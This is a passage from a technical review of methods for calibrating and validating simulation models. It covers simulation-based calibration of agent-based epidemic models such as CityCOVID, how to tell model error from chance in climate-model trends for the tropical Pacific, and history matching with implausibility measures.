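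The shapes also have the same meaning. *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (2025) explains that a U shape, for example, indicates a posterior that is too narrow.

Neighbouring draws in a Markov chain resemble each other, which makes the rank histogram uneven even when the chain has converged, so the modeller keeps only widely spaced draws. Chance also makes the histogram uneven, and *Modelling variability power spectra of active galaxies from irregular time series* (2025) compares its ranks with a band that allows for this at the 99 per cent level. It also uses two different samplers, which agree in most cases. If two samplers agree and the ranks are still uneven, the likelihood is a more probable cause than the sampling.

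### Two methods tested on a small epidemic

*Calibration verification for stochastic agent-based disease spread models* (Horii, Gould and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to two ways of fitting an epidemic simulator. Team members Jaideep Ray and Cosmin Safta had also worked on the 2024 calibration of CityCOVID.

In their simulator, 100 agents move at random inside a square, and the disease spreads when an infectious agent comes close to a susceptible one. The only unknown parameter is mobility, which limits how far an agent can move in a step. A second version has two squares with 100 agents each and adds a second unknown parameter, the probability that an agent jumps from one square to the other.

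The first method estimated the likelihood from simulator runs. Horii and colleagues ran the simulator 5,000 times at each point on a grid of parameter values. They divided each epidemic into five periods and used the runs to estimate the probability of every possible number of new infections in each period. To get the likelihood of a whole epidemic, they multiplied the probabilities for the five periods, as if the periods were independent. They then sampled the posterior with 75,000 MCMC steps.

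The second method was ABC. They ran the simulator 85,000 times with input values drawn from the prior and compared each run's curve of cumulative infections with the data. The final version used only the closest 230 or so runs to estimate the posterior, with more weight on closer matches.

The tests used 1,000 artificial epidemics in the one-parameter version and 1,666 in the two-parameter version. With the first method, the true values ranked very low or very high far too often in both versions, so the posteriors were too narrow. With ABC, the rank histograms were consistent with flat ones. Chi-squared tests gave p-values of 0.38 for mobility in the one-parameter version, and 0.31 for mobility and 0.40 for jumping in the two-parameter version.

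The first method's fault lay mainly in the likelihood. The chains had usually converged. They matched a posterior computed point by point on a grid, and in the one-parameter version each chain held as much information as about 10,600 independent draws on average. Horii and colleagues suspect that the fault came from assuming the five periods were independent and from the information lost by reducing each epidemic to five numbers. In the extreme case where the last four periods only repeat the evidence of the first, multiplying the five probabilities raises the likelihood to the fifth power. With a bell-shaped posterior and a wide prior, a 95 per cent interval would then contain the true value only 62 per cent of the time.

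The problem was clear in an epidemic with no new infections. Many combinations of low mobility and rare jumping can produce this outcome, but the first method put nearly all the probability on a tiny corner of the parameter space. The ABC posterior was much closer to the spread of settings that produced no new infections.

A more common check did not give a clear warning. Horii and colleagues took 100 artificial epidemics, fitted each with the first method, and ran the simulator at 500 posterior draws. In 80 cases, the whole epidemic curve stayed within the 95 per cent band of these runs. The other 20 are hard to interpret, because the band covers 95 per cent of runs at each point in time, so even a correct fit will produce some curves that leave it at some point. They ran this check only on the first method, so its result can't be compared with ABC. A modeller with one real epidemic would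 most likely have seen a curve inside the band.

Horii and colleagues attribute ABC's advantage to this particular set-up and warn that the method would need far too many runs if there were many parameters.

### Limits of the test

Flat ranks do not prove that the fitting is correct. A method that ignored the data and returned draws from the prior would also produce a flat histogram, because the true value is drawn from the prior too. When Horii and colleagues smoothed the ABC posteriors so heavily that they resembled the prior, the ranks began to look better. The CRPS of the parameter estimates exposed the problem because it also penalizes a posterior for being too wide.

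The modeller can also rank something other than a parameter. According to *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022), the choice of quantity affects which faults the test can detect. If the modeller ranks the likelihood of the artificial data at each draw, a method that returns the prior would now produce mostly high ranks, because the true value usually fits those data better than a random draw from the prior does. For a simulator with opposite biases, a useful quantity is the predicted number of deaths per hospitalization. If its true value regularly exceeds the fitted ones, the fitting itself is making this ratio too low.

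The test does not detect a prior range that excludes the real value, because it draws all its true values from that range. It also does not test the simulator, because the simulator generates both the artificial data and the fits. Ruhlmann and colleagues trained one method only on simulations, then ranked known parameter values using data from a different source, which the simulator did not represent exactly. The ranks were clearly uneven. This version of the test needs real cases with known parameters, which are available in a laboratory but not in an epidemic.

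### Surrogate error in CityCOVID

In the 2024 calibration of CityCOVID, the surrogate's rank histograms were much more balanced than the simulator's. A perfect surrogate would give the same forecasts as the simulator at the same parameter settings. Unless the contrast comes entirely from comparing daily changes with running totals, the surrogate and CityCOVID give different outputs near the best fit.

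Such a difference can create a bias even if the simulator has no fault. Suppose the surrogate predicts 3 per cent more deaths than CityCOVID at the same settings. The calibration picks settings at which the surrogate matches the records, so CityCOVID underpredicts deaths by about 3 per cent at those settings. On a total of 2,000 deaths, that is a shortfall of 60, more than the CRPS of 35 for the MCMC fit. The surrogate's median error was under 5 per cent, so an error of this size is quite possible.

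The IMABC calibration did not use a surrogate, yet its forecasts were biased in the same directions as those from the MCMC fit, and its histogram for deaths was slightly further from flat. Surrogate error therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though it may have added to the bias in the MCMC fit.

Robertson and colleagues could measure the surrogate's contribution without running CityCOVID again. They could run the surrogate at the 100 posterior settings they had already tried in CityCOVID and average the signed differences between the two models' results for each outcome. An average near zero for deaths would rule out the surrogate as a cause of the shortfall.

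They could also use their training runs for a full simulation-based calibration, which they do not report. Each run is an artificial Chicago epidemic with known parameters. They could hold out 200 of the 700 settings, train the surrogate on the other 500, and fit one run from each held-out setting as if it were the real record. The 2025 calibration took 45 minutes on a laptop, so 200 fits would take about 150 hours. If these fits also predicted too many hospitalizations and too few deaths, the fitting would be the source of the error. If the fits were unbiased, the modeller could look for the cause in the inputs, the data and the simulator.

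### A wrong scenario or a wrong model

Forecasts often depend on inputs that nobody knows in advance, such as how many people will accept a vaccine. Suppose the town's modeller assumes that 30 per cent of residents will be vaccinated and forecasts 1,000 admissions, but 50 per cent are vaccinated and the hospital admits 700 people. The forecast was 300 too high, but this comparison does not show whether the simulator was wrong.

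To find out, the modeller reruns the simulator with the real vaccination rate. If $f(u)$ is the forecast for input $u$ and $y$ is the observation, then

$$f(u_{\text{assumed}}) - y = \big[f(u_{\text{assumed}}) - f(u_{\text{real}})\big] + \big[f(u_{\text{real}}) - y\big].$$

Suppose the rerun gives 600 admissions. The wrong input then accounts for an error of +400 and the simulator for −100. So the simulator underpredicts when given the right input, even though the published forecast was too high.

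Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, point out that the two errors can also cancel, so a forecast may match the observations almost perfectly even though the simulator is badly wrong. They also warn that a rerun measures the simulator's error only under the conditions that occurred. Two simulators can have the same error at 50 per cent vaccination but very different errors at 30 per cent, which matters if officials used the 30 per cent forecast to make a decision.

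One study used artificial epidemics in 50 places to compare three ways of estimating forecast error under the assumed conditions. The forecasts assumed vaccination rates of 30 and 50 per cent, while the real rates were between the two.

- Comparing each observation with the forecast for the nearest assumed rate gave biased estimates of the simulators' error.
- Rerunning the simulators at the real rates, and then modelling how the error changed with the rate, reproduced the spread of true errors in 14 of 20 comparisons.
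- Estimating from the other places what would have happened at the assumed rates did so in 10 of 20.

Howerton and Lessler generally prefer the last approach when a good statistical model of the outcomes is available. A drawback of reruns is that the modeller must not use anything learned since the forecast except the value of the input. The experiment tested all three approaches under favourable conditions, with perfect records and simulators that had nearly the right structure.

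The CityCOVID calibrations covered a past epidemic, so they did not require a guess about future policy, but they still depended on other inputs, such as the ages of the simulated residents. An error in the ages of hospital patients can have the same effect on predicted deaths as a wrong death probability. Suppose 5 per cent of younger patients and 25 per cent of older patients die. If a quarter of the patients are older, 10 per cent of all patients die, but if half are older, 15 per cent die. A simulator with the right probabilities but too few older patients would therefore predict too few deaths per hospitalization. The modeller can check for this by comparing the ages of simulated and real patients. If they differ, the cause may be a wrong population file, which is an input error, or wrong rules about who meets whom, which is a structural error.

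### Under-reporting and noisy records

Records can miss events. Fadikar, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Improved Uncertainty Quantification of Stochastic Epidemic Models Using Sequential Monte Carlo*, allow for this by assuming that the authorities record each event with probability $\rho$. If $N_t$ events occur on day $t$, the recorded number is

$$y_t \sim \text{Binomial}(N_t, \rho).$$

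They estimate $\rho$ together with the transmission rate and let both change from one period of the epidemic to the next. They demonstrate the method on artificial data from a simulator of COVID-19 in Chicago.

Estimating $\rho$ can remove a conflict between two outcomes without identifying its cause. In the example with 1,000 recorded hospitalizations and 150 deaths, the simulator matches both records exactly if $\rho$ is 2/3 for hospitalizations, but also if reporting is complete and 15 per cent of patients die. Distinguishing these explanations requires other evidence, such as an audit that looks for unrecorded patients. For infections, blood surveys can help because they detect antibodies in people whose infections were never reported. *Coupled epidemiological and wastewater modeling at the urban scale* fitted an agent-based simulator of Munich to estimates that combined reported cases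 with blood surveys.

Patients missing from the hospital records could explain the direction of CityCOVID's errors. Tests were scarce in March 2020, and if hospitals did not count untested patients as COVID-19 cases, the bed records were too low and the simulator would appear to overpredict. The overprediction should then have shrunk as testing expanded. According to the group's slides from February 2024, the opposite biases did occur early on, but many other faults could produce the same timing.

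Underestimating either the random noise in the records or the random error that builds up in the simulator from day to day also makes forecasts look too narrow. Wilkinson, Suphawan and Kypraios (2012), in *Diagnostic plots for dynamical systems*, suggest separating the two by forecasting over periods of different lengths. Record noise affects each observation once, but the simulator's error accumulates, so after $k$ days the forecast variance is roughly $k\sigma^2 + \tau^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the simulator's daily error variance and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the record noise. In their example, both variances are 1, but the modeller sets one of them to 0.1. The table shows the assumed forecast variance as a share of the true one, calculated from this formula.

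| Days ahead | Record noise set too low | Simulator error set too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.18 |

The two mistakes look the same in a one-day forecast, but over longer periods the effect of the first fades and the effect of the second grows. Wrong equations resemble the second case, and according to Wilkinson and colleagues, the errors they cause tend to keep the same sign for many days in a row. The test requires a simulator that the modeller can update with each day's data, which is difficult with 2.7 million agents.

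### Records that count something else

Even complete records can differ from what the simulator counts. If an authority dates deaths by the day it receives the report, the record lags behind the simulator. While an epidemic is doubling every five days, a five-day delay halves the recorded number, so a correct simulator appears to overpredict. After the peak, it appears to underpredict. A bias that changes sign at the peak is a reason to check how the deaths were dated.

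The bed and death records may also cover different people. Ozik and colleagues and Binois and colleagues describe both of CityCOVID's data series as covering Chicago residents. But *Modeling robust COVID-19 intensive care unit occupancy thresholds for imposing mitigation*, another study of the city's 2020 epidemic, counted beds for every confirmed COVID-19 patient in a Chicago hospital, without information on where the patients lived. If CityCOVID's bed data had the same coverage, they would include suburban patients and omit residents treated outside the city. A net inflow of suburban patients would make the recorded beds too high compared with residents' deaths, so the simulator would tend to underpredict beds and overpredict deaths. The opposite happened, so this mismatch could explain CityCOVID's biases only if more residents went to hospitals outside the city than suburban patients came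 in.

Deaths outside hospitals are a better candidate. CityCOVID's death series includes them, but Ozik and colleagues and Robertson and colleagues do not report what share of the total they make up. Both groups describe the disease states but do not specify whether an agent can die without first entering hospital. None of the fitted parameters controlled deaths directly, so the calibration could not add deaths at home or in nursing homes.

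Suppose every simulated death happens in hospital and the simulated hospital death rate is correct. If a share $q$ of the recorded deaths occurred elsewhere, a simulator with the right number of hospital patients produces only a fraction $1-q$ of the recorded deaths. A share of 5 per cent would leave it about 100 deaths short by early June, and 25 per cent about 500 short. The CRPS values for deaths were 35 and 43, probably for running totals, so even a small share could account for errors of this size. Compensating for the missing deaths would make the simulator overpredict hospitalizations, as in the earlier example with 50 missing deaths.

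This would produce both of CityCOVID's biases without the low hospital death rate that Robertson and colleagues diagnosed. If the simulator cannot represent deaths outside hospital, it lacks a process, but the modeller can still make a fair comparison by using only the hospital deaths in the data. This should be possible because US death certificates record the place of death. If the shortfall disappears, the hospital death rate was not the problem.

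### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that need no new simulator runs, and to test the fitting before interpreting any refit.

1. Compare definitions. Confirm that the simulator and the records cover the same people, places and dates, and count deaths in the same settings.
2. Look for missing events, using audits, blood surveys or changes in testing. Fit a reporting probability only if such evidence limits its range.
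3. Replace assumed inputs with their real values, rerun the simulator, and measure the bias again for each outcome.
4. Start several chains at different settings and compare their posteriors.
5. Look for posteriors that press against a limit. Widen those ranges and refit, and also widen any range that came from an earlier calibration.
6. Run the simulator and the surrogate at the same posterior settings, and average the signed difference for each outcome.
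7. Carry out simulation-based calibration with artificial data from the full simulator. Rank the predicted outcomes as well as the parameters.
8. Refit to each outcome separately, then to both with different weights, and allow for correlation between neighbouring days.

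## Telling model error from chance when history happens only once

A simulator can pass all of these checks and still forecast the outcome wrongly, because chance also affects real events. Chicago had one epidemic in the spring of 2020. If more of the first infected people had worked in nursing homes, the virus might have killed several hundred more residents.

### Why an average over 50 seeds is not enough

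Suppose CityCOVID is exactly right, and that single runs at the best parameter setting scatter around an average of 2,000 deaths with a standard deviation of 300 (a figure invented for this example). An average over 50 seeds has a standard deviation of $300/\sqrt{50} = 42$. If the remaining uncertainty about the parameters adds a standard deviation of 50, an ensemble of such averages has a standard deviation of 66, and its 95 per cent band extends 129 deaths either side of the centre. The real epidemic is like a single run, with a standard deviation of 300, so it falls outside the band about two times in three even though nothing is wrong with the simulator. Running more seeds narrows the band, so the epidemic falls outside it more often. With 5,000 seeds per setting, the band extends 98 deaths either side, and the epidemic falls outside it three times in four.

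Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that their "mean-model" does not fully account for CityCOVID's randomness, and they call averaging the most common approach to forecasting with agent-based models. Averaging is a sensible way to estimate a simulator's mean behavior, but it removes the information needed to judge whether one city's record is unusual.

Two in three is too pessimistic for a fitted simulator, because calibration compensates for some of the luck. If an epidemic happens to spread fast, the fitted transmission rate comes out too high and the simulated totals still follow the observed ones. But none of CityCOVID's fitted parameters controls how many patients die, so calibration can't compensate for luck in the number of deaths per hospitalization. If 2,000 deaths are expected and each patient's fate is independent of the others', the total has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2000}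 \approx 45$. The CRPS values for deaths were similar, at 35 and 43. Outbreaks in nursing homes would add to the scatter, because many frail people catch the virus at once.

Luck can also make a running total look persistently biased. If chance variation is equally large every day, then in about a fifth of all possible histories the recorded total is above its expected value on at least 90 per cent of days. This fraction is only a rough guide for Chicago, where deaths were rarer in March than in April and chance variation therefore differed between days. Still, a record in which cumulative deaths exceed the forecast almost every day is weaker evidence of model error than it looks.

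### Comparing Chicago with single runs

*Staying on Track* plots 30 single runs at each of ten parameter settings from the 2021 calibration. The averages follow the Chicago data well, but many individual runs stray far from them.

Robertson and colleagues ran 100 posterior settings with 50 seeds each, and these 5,000 runs allow a better comparison. For each run, they could divide total deaths by the total days patients spent in hospital, then see where Chicago's ratio ranks. Chance would be a plausible explanation for the opposite biases if 1,000 runs had a ratio at least as high as Chicago's, but a poor explanation if only five did. Because the settings were fitted to the same record, Chicago would look slightly more typical than it should, so a borderline result would need a stricter test.

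Some evidence suggests that single runs can match both hospitalizations and deaths. *Staying on Track* describes a search of up to 3,000 runs over three parameters and the random seed. Each run's score was the sum of its relative errors in the two outcomes over all the days. Four runs scored below 10 and another 48 scored between 10 and 15. If the sum covers the 91 days from April to June, a score of 10 is an average error of about 5.5 per cent.

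This shows that CityCOVID can produce histories close to Chicago's, but four in 3,000 is not the probability of such a history, because the search was designed to find good matches. An error of 5.5 per cent is also too large to rule out the bias, since a run could meet the strictest threshold with deaths about 5 per cent too low throughout, a shortfall of 100 deaths by early June.

### A test for one trend

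Climate scientists, who have worked on this problem for longer, distinguish the climate's response to external forcing, such as greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions, from internal variability, the fluctuations that the atmosphere and oceans produce by themselves. El Niño, a warming of the eastern tropical Pacific that recurs every few years, is internal variability, and some ocean fluctuations last for decades. To separate the two in a model, researchers use a large ensemble, a set of many runs with the same forcing but slightly different starting states. The average of the runs estimates the forced response, and their spread shows how much a single history can differ from that average because of internal variability.

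Suppose 50 runs of a climate model give a region of ocean an average warming of 0.20 °C per decade, with a standard deviation of $s = 0.05$ between runs. The observed warming is 0.08 °C per decade. If the model is right, the gap between the observation and the average of $n$ runs has a variance of $s^2(1 + 1/n)$, as in the earlier check on ensemble spread. The test divides the gap by its standard deviation:

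$$t = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{ensemble mean}}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}} = \frac{0.08 - 0.20}{0.05\sqrt{1 + 1/50}} \approx -2.4.$$

If the trends are normally distributed, a correct model would give a value at least this far from zero, in either direction, about 2 per cent of the time.

Dividing by $s/\sqrt{n}$, the uncertainty in the ensemble mean alone, is a common mistake. It gives −17 here, and the magnitude keeps growing as researchers add runs. The correct value stays near −2.4 however many runs there are, because more runs cannot reduce the chance variation in the observed trend.

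The test assumes that the model's internal variability matches the real climate's. If real trends have a standard deviation of 0.08 instead of 0.05, the same gap is only 1.5 standard deviations. The test also ignores measurement error. An uncertainty of 0.03 in the observed trend would change the result from −2.4 to −2.0 standard deviations, which is on the edge of significance at the 5 per cent level.

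### Searching a hundred regions

Suppose a researcher applies this test to 100 regions and the model is right in all of them. On average, two regions will still give a result as extreme as −2.4. If the regions are independent, the chance of at least one such result is 88 per cent, so a researcher who maps all 100 and writes a paper about the worst one will usually be describing an apparent model error that is due to chance.

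The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5 per cent means testing each region at the 0.05 per cent level, which here requires a value beyond about ±3.7. The observed trend would have to be below roughly 0.01 °C per decade to count as a discrepancy, so 0.08 would no longer qualify.

Neighbouring parts of an ocean warm and cool together, so real regions are not independent. If the 100 regions behave like 20 independent blocks of five, the chance of at least one extreme block falls to 35 per cent, but each false alarm then covers five adjoining regions and looks like a coherent physical pattern. A better correction is to treat each ensemble member in turn as if it were the observations, search all 100 regions, and record the worst result. The worst result from the real observations can then be compared fairly with these, because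 they include the correlations between regions.

Few published comparisons come from a single planned test. In *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers are more likely to find discrepancies by chance as they examine more variables, regions and periods, and that a discrepancy is probably easier to publish than a success.

### Where climate models warmed too much and too little

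Their review collects both kinds of result. The table lists trends that bear on opposite errors in temperature, mostly since 1979.

| Trend | Observations | Climate models |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature difference between the western and eastern tropical Pacific | Grew | Shrank in most runs |
| Surface temperature of the Southern Ocean | Fell slightly | Rose in nearly all runs |
| Arctic temperature | Rose strongly | Range of runs includes the observed rise |
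| Arctic warming relative to the rest of the planet | Large | Possibly too small |
| Summer heat extremes in western and central Europe | Rose sharply | Typically rose less |

The Arctic entries show how the direction of an error can depend on the measure. Suppose the Arctic warms by 3 °C in both the model and reality, while the planet warms by 1.0 °C in the model and 0.8 °C in reality. The model then gets Arctic warming right but underestimates the ratio of Arctic to global warming, giving 3 instead of 3.75. Simpson and colleagues add that internal variability probably raised the observed ratio in recent decades. They also cite an analysis of an older generation of models in which only the runs with too much global warming reproduced the observed loss of Arctic sea ice.

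The European shortfall is less settled than the table suggests. The review counts it as a discrepancy, and some of the studies it cites link the extra heat to changes in atmospheric circulation. But in her slides, Shaw, one of the review's two lead authors, counts studies from 2024 and 2025 on European summer heat waves among the models' successes.

The evidence for excess warming is strongest in the Pacific. Simpson and colleagues compared the observed trend in the temperature difference between west and east from 1979 to 2023 with the trends in 495 model runs. For the observations, they used 200 temperature reconstructions that vary to reflect measurement uncertainty. Only one run had a trend as large as the central estimate of the reconstructions, and only 20 had one as large as the smallest. The proportion of runs that match the observations is therefore between 0.2 and 4 per cent, depending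 on the size of the measurement error.

The same data contain two opposite errors. Model runs with less warming in the eastern Pacific also have less global warming. Most models get the long-term global rise about right but warm the tropical Pacific too much. A run that matched the small warming observed there would therefore tend to warm the planet too little.

An earlier dispute shows that such apparent discrepancies can shrink. Between 1998 and 2012, global warming seemed to pause while the ensemble mean of climate models continued to rise. The pause was most pronounced in an older dataset, and its apparent size depended partly on how researchers treated sparsely measured Arctic regions. Many people, especially in public debate, had also compared the observations with the ensemble mean instead of individual runs. When researchers forced a model's tropical Pacific to follow the observed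 temperatures, the model reproduced the slowdown. This left the smaller question of why the Pacific behaved as it did.

### The case for internal variability

The observed Pacific trend could be a rare natural fluctuation, or a less rare one if models produce too little variability on long timescales. Planton, Vialard and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Variability Insufficient to Explain Recent Equatorial Pacific Trends*, found that models do underestimate this variability, partly because they rarely simulate extreme El Niños, when the temperature difference across the Pacific can nearly vanish. Fewer than 1 per cent of runs matched the observed trend before the researchers corrected for this underestimate, and about 5 per cent did afterwards.

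Planton and colleagues conclude that natural variability alone is very unlikely to explain the mismatch between simulated and observed Pacific trends. That is fair if the Pacific trend was the only one anyone tested, but if it was the worst of many, a 5 per cent result is unremarkable because chance alone would often produce one.

Some statistical methods that try to split a single temperature record into forced and internal parts also point to internal variability. *Disentangling Forced and Internal Climate Variability in Single Realizations* (2026) attributes the cooling of the eastern Pacific between 1985 and 2014 to internal variability. However, its method would also count a forced response of the disputed kind as internal, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot settle the question.

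### The case for model error

In the Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *A Climate Change Signal in the Tropical Pacific*, the climate scientist Richard Seager points out that the discrepancy has persisted for 27 years and has increased. If it were only the product of a wide search, it should have faded as new data arrived. The article describes two patterns in the Pacific, a natural oscillation and a trend that has emerged steadily since the mid-1950s. The growth alone does not rule out chance, because a slow natural fluctuation can also last for decades and successive trends share most of their data.

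Seager, Henderson and Cane (2022), in *Persistent Discrepancies between Observed and Modeled Trends in the Tropical Pacific Ocean*, found the observed trends at or beyond the edge of modelled variability. That result could depend on the dates chosen, since a trend can change a lot when its first or last year does. *Tropical Pacific zonal SST gradient trends* (Seager, Sugiura and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested every period of at least 20 years since 1870, using 14 large ensembles and five observational datasets. No model captured any of the trends of 30 years or longer that ended in the last ten years of the record.

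Byrne, Seager and Smerdon (2026), in *CMIP6 models cannot capture long-term forced changes in the tropical Pacific*, extended the analysis to 2024, with 337 runs from 14 large ensembles. They found that in the models that matched the observed trends, the forced response still weakened the temperature difference, but excessive internal variability offset this weakening in some runs. This is compatible with Planton and colleagues' finding that variability is too weak in models generally, since a few models can have too much. A run that matches the observed trends therefore does not necessarily have the correct forced response.

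A comparison of many statistical methods gives further support, although the methods disagree. *Attribution of Pacific trend discrepancies* (Jnglin Wills, Deser and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that tested each method on large ensembles, where the forced response is known, and then applied it to observations. Methods with steady estimates but larger biases attributed the Pacific discrepancy mostly to internal variability, while those with noisier estimates but little bias attributed it mostly to the forced response. Jnglin Wills and colleagues give more weight to the noisy methods because the steady ones had learned their biases from climate models. That seems right, since a method trained on the models under suspicion is a poor test of them, but it means the case for model error rests on the less precise estimates.

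A known mechanism would also make model error a more convincing explanation. A team led by Sarah Kang reproduced the observed Pacific pattern in a simulation with a 5 km ocean grid and a 10 km atmosphere grid, according to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *New Generation of Climate Models Sheds First Light on Long-Standing Pacific Puzzle*. In the simulation, warming causes ocean eddies, which are swirls a few tens of kilometres wide, to carry less heat towards the pole, so part of the Southern Ocean cools. The cooling reaches the subtropical Pacific, where stronger trade winds and more low cloud amplify it. Standard climate models have grids too coarse to represent the eddies, and only a few have a strong enough cloud response.

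One matching simulation is a single sample, just as the real history is, so the match may be due to chance. Finer grids do not always improve the match. *Remote Influences of Land Surface Temperature* (2026) examines ten historical runs of CM4X, another high-resolution model. The runs generally miss the observed Pacific trends, and only a few show cooling in the south-east. A run can also match observations for the wrong reason. In *Assessing Earth's Energy Imbalance Trend in the Early 21st Century* (2026), one run of a high-resolution model matched the observed trend in the heat that the planet absorbs. It did so because large areas of open water formed in the Antarctic sea ice, which did not happen in reality.

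The two explanations may have a common cause. Many climate models produce a false band of rain south of the equator in the Pacific. In *Pacific Warming Pattern Discrepancy Linked to Spurious Rainband in Climate Models*, Wills and DiNezio (2026) found that models with a weaker false band have stronger decade-to-decade variability and a forced warming pattern closer to the observations. Correcting the rain band would widen the range of simulated trends and move its centre. The evidence now favours some error in the forced response, but nobody has established how much of the gap that error explains.

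### What the newest observations add

Observations up to 2024 strengthened the case for model error, but those from 2026 partly favour internal variability. The eastern Pacific was cooler than average until early in the year, and then a very strong El Niño developed. On 8 October, the Climate Prediction Center's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) gave it an 83 per cent chance of exceeding every event since 1950 in October to December. By 30 November, sea surface temperatures were 3.9 °C above average in a broad eastern region and 5.2 °C above off South America, according to the Center's *ENSO* (2026). Keating (2026), in *‘Simply staggering’*, reports that the El Niño will probably peak at the end of the year.

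A warm east reduces the temperature difference across the Pacific, which moves recent trends closer to those in the models. A single El Niño can therefore change the conclusion drawn from a short trend, but it barely affects a long one. In a least-squares fit to $n$ years, a final year 1 °C below the trend line of the other years lowers the slope by $6/(n(n+1))$ °C per year. This is 0.14 °C per decade for a 20-year trend and 0.026 °C per decade for the 48 years from 1979 to 2026.

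The event also supports Planton and colleagues' point that the real Pacific produces extremes that models rarely simulate. But the event does not show that the models' forced response is right, because El Niño will end and the long-term trend may resume. A fair test would extend the period to 2026 or later and compare it with runs from models that simulate such extremes realistically.

The trend in Antarctic sea ice has also reversed. The ice expanded for decades, contrary to most model runs, then suddenly contracted in recent years. The expansion may have been a long natural fluctuation, or the forced decline may just have started late. The Pacific and the Southern Ocean influence each other, so their discrepancies with the models are not independent evidence.

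### Climate models with shared ancestors

The number of models that share a bias can also mislead, because research centres copy components from one another, maintain several versions of the same model, and use the same estimates of past pollution and volcanic eruptions. Simpson and colleagues warn that including too many related models gives a false picture of how much model structures differ. They suggest giving less weight to related models and to models with many runs. All runs of one model share its errors, so the 495 runs in their Pacific comparison amount to fewer than 495 independent tests.

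A simple formula shows how quickly relatedness reduces the evidence. If the errors of $K$ models have equal variance and each pair has a correlation of $\rho$, the average of all $K$ is as uncertain as the average of

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent models. For 41 models, a correlation of 0.1 leaves the equivalent of eight, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves two. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$.

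Models can share errors without sharing code. If eddies are as important as Kang's simulation suggests, two teams that wrote their code separately would make the same mistake by choosing grids too coarse to represent them. Shared inputs have a similar effect. The previous generation of models missed the observed weakening of summer storms in the northern hemisphere, but the current generation captures it. Researchers have attributed the improvement partly to different estimates of aerosol pollution, although they have tested that explanation rigorously in only one model.

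Researchers compare even fully independent models with the same history. If the real climate happened to warm 2.4 standard deviations less than expected, 41 perfect models would all overpredict the warming. The two CityCOVID calibrations that produced opposite biases shared both the simulator and the Chicago record, so any luck in that record affected both comparisons.

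## Testing whether any parameter setting removes the bias

A bias too large to be chance may still disappear at parameter values that nobody has tried. History matching can test this by discarding every parameter setting whose output lies too far from the observations. If none remain, no setting within the ranges searched removes the bias. Bayesian calibration is a poor test because it rescales the probabilities to add up to one, however small they all were, and so returns a posterior even when no setting fits the data.

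### How history matching works

Williamson, Blaker and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and removing structural biases in climate models with history matching*, recommend the following procedure:

1. Choose a range for every uncertain parameter and run the simulator at settings spread across those ranges, varying all the parameters at once.
2. Train a surrogate on the runs. For any untried setting, it must give both a predicted output and a variance for the error in that prediction.
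3. Use the surrogate to compute the implausibility of a very large number of settings.
4. Discard the settings whose implausibility exceeds a threshold, usually 3.
5. Run the simulator again at settings that remain, train a better surrogate there, and repeat. Each round is called a wave.

The implausibility of a setting $x$ is the gap between the observation $z$ and the surrogate's mean prediction, measured in standard deviations:

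$$I(x) = \frac{|z - \mathbb{E}[f(x)]|}{\sqrt{V_{\text{surrogate}}(x) + V_{\text{discrepancy}} + V_{\text{observation}}}}.$$

With several observations, the modeller usually calculates an implausibility for each and uses the largest. The threshold of 3 comes from a theorem that at least 95 per cent of any single-peaked probability distribution lies within three standard deviations of its mean.

Take the simulator from earlier sections that sends $\theta$ people to hospital, where 10 per cent of them die. The records show 1,000 hospitalizations and 150 deaths, with standard deviations of 40 and 4. Suppose the simulator is slow, so the modeller needs a surrogate, and $\theta$ could be anywhere from 500 to 2,000. After the first wave, the surrogate is right on average, but its errors have standard deviations of 120 hospitalizations and 12 deaths. The modeller allows for no discrepancy. At $\theta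 = 1250$ the surrogate predicts 1,250 hospitalizations and 125 deaths, so

$$I_H = \frac{250}{\sqrt{120^2 + 0 + 40^2}} = 1.98, \qquad I_D = \frac{25}{\sqrt{12^2 + 0 + 4^2}} = 1.98.$$

The setting $\theta = 1250$ is not ruled out, and neither is any other value from 1,121 to 1,379. The modeller runs a second wave of simulations in that range, which reduces the surrogate's standard deviations to 30 and 3. Both implausibilities at $\theta = 1250$ rise to 5. The hospital record now rules out every value above 1,150 and the death record rules out every value below 1,350, so no value in the range is compatible with both records.

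Settings survived the first wave only because the surrogate was inaccurate, so Williamson and colleagues call the remaining settings "not ruled out yet". Surviving one wave is therefore weak evidence that the simulator can match the data.

### What an empty space means

If no parameter settings remain, the simulator cannot match all the observations at once, given the ranges searched and the uncertainties stated. The simulator may be wrong, but a range may also have been too narrow, the surrogate may be less accurate than its variance implies, or the records may contain an error the modeller did not allow for.

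The risk of wrongly ruling out every parameter setting grows with the number of observations. In the worst case that the theorem allows, a correct setting fails each comparison 5 per cent of the time, so it would fail at least one of ten independent comparisons 40 per cent of the time. With normally distributed errors, the figure is under 3 per cent. Some modellers therefore discard a setting only if its second- or third-largest implausibility is above 3. With only two outcomes, hospitalizations and deaths, that precaution would be a mistake because it would keep every setting that matched either one and miss the conflict between them.

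The order of the comparisons also affects which output appears to have a structural error. If the modeller first keeps only the settings that match hospitalizations, none of the remaining settings matches deaths, and the error appears to be in deaths. In the opposite order, the error appears to be in hospitalizations. Williamson and colleagues accept this and advise modellers to begin with the outputs that matter most.

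A more serious difficulty is that the modeller has to choose the discrepancy variance before the test, which seems to require already knowing the size of the structural error. Williamson and colleagues suggest treating the variance as a tolerance, the amount of error the modeller is prepared to accept. The table shows how the result in the hospital example depends on this choice. It uses the second-wave surrogate and gives the standard deviation of the discrepancy as a percentage of each recorded number.

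| Tolerance | $\theta$ allowed by hospitalizations | $\theta$ allowed by deaths | $\theta$ allowed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 850 to 1,150 | 1,350 to 1,650 | none |
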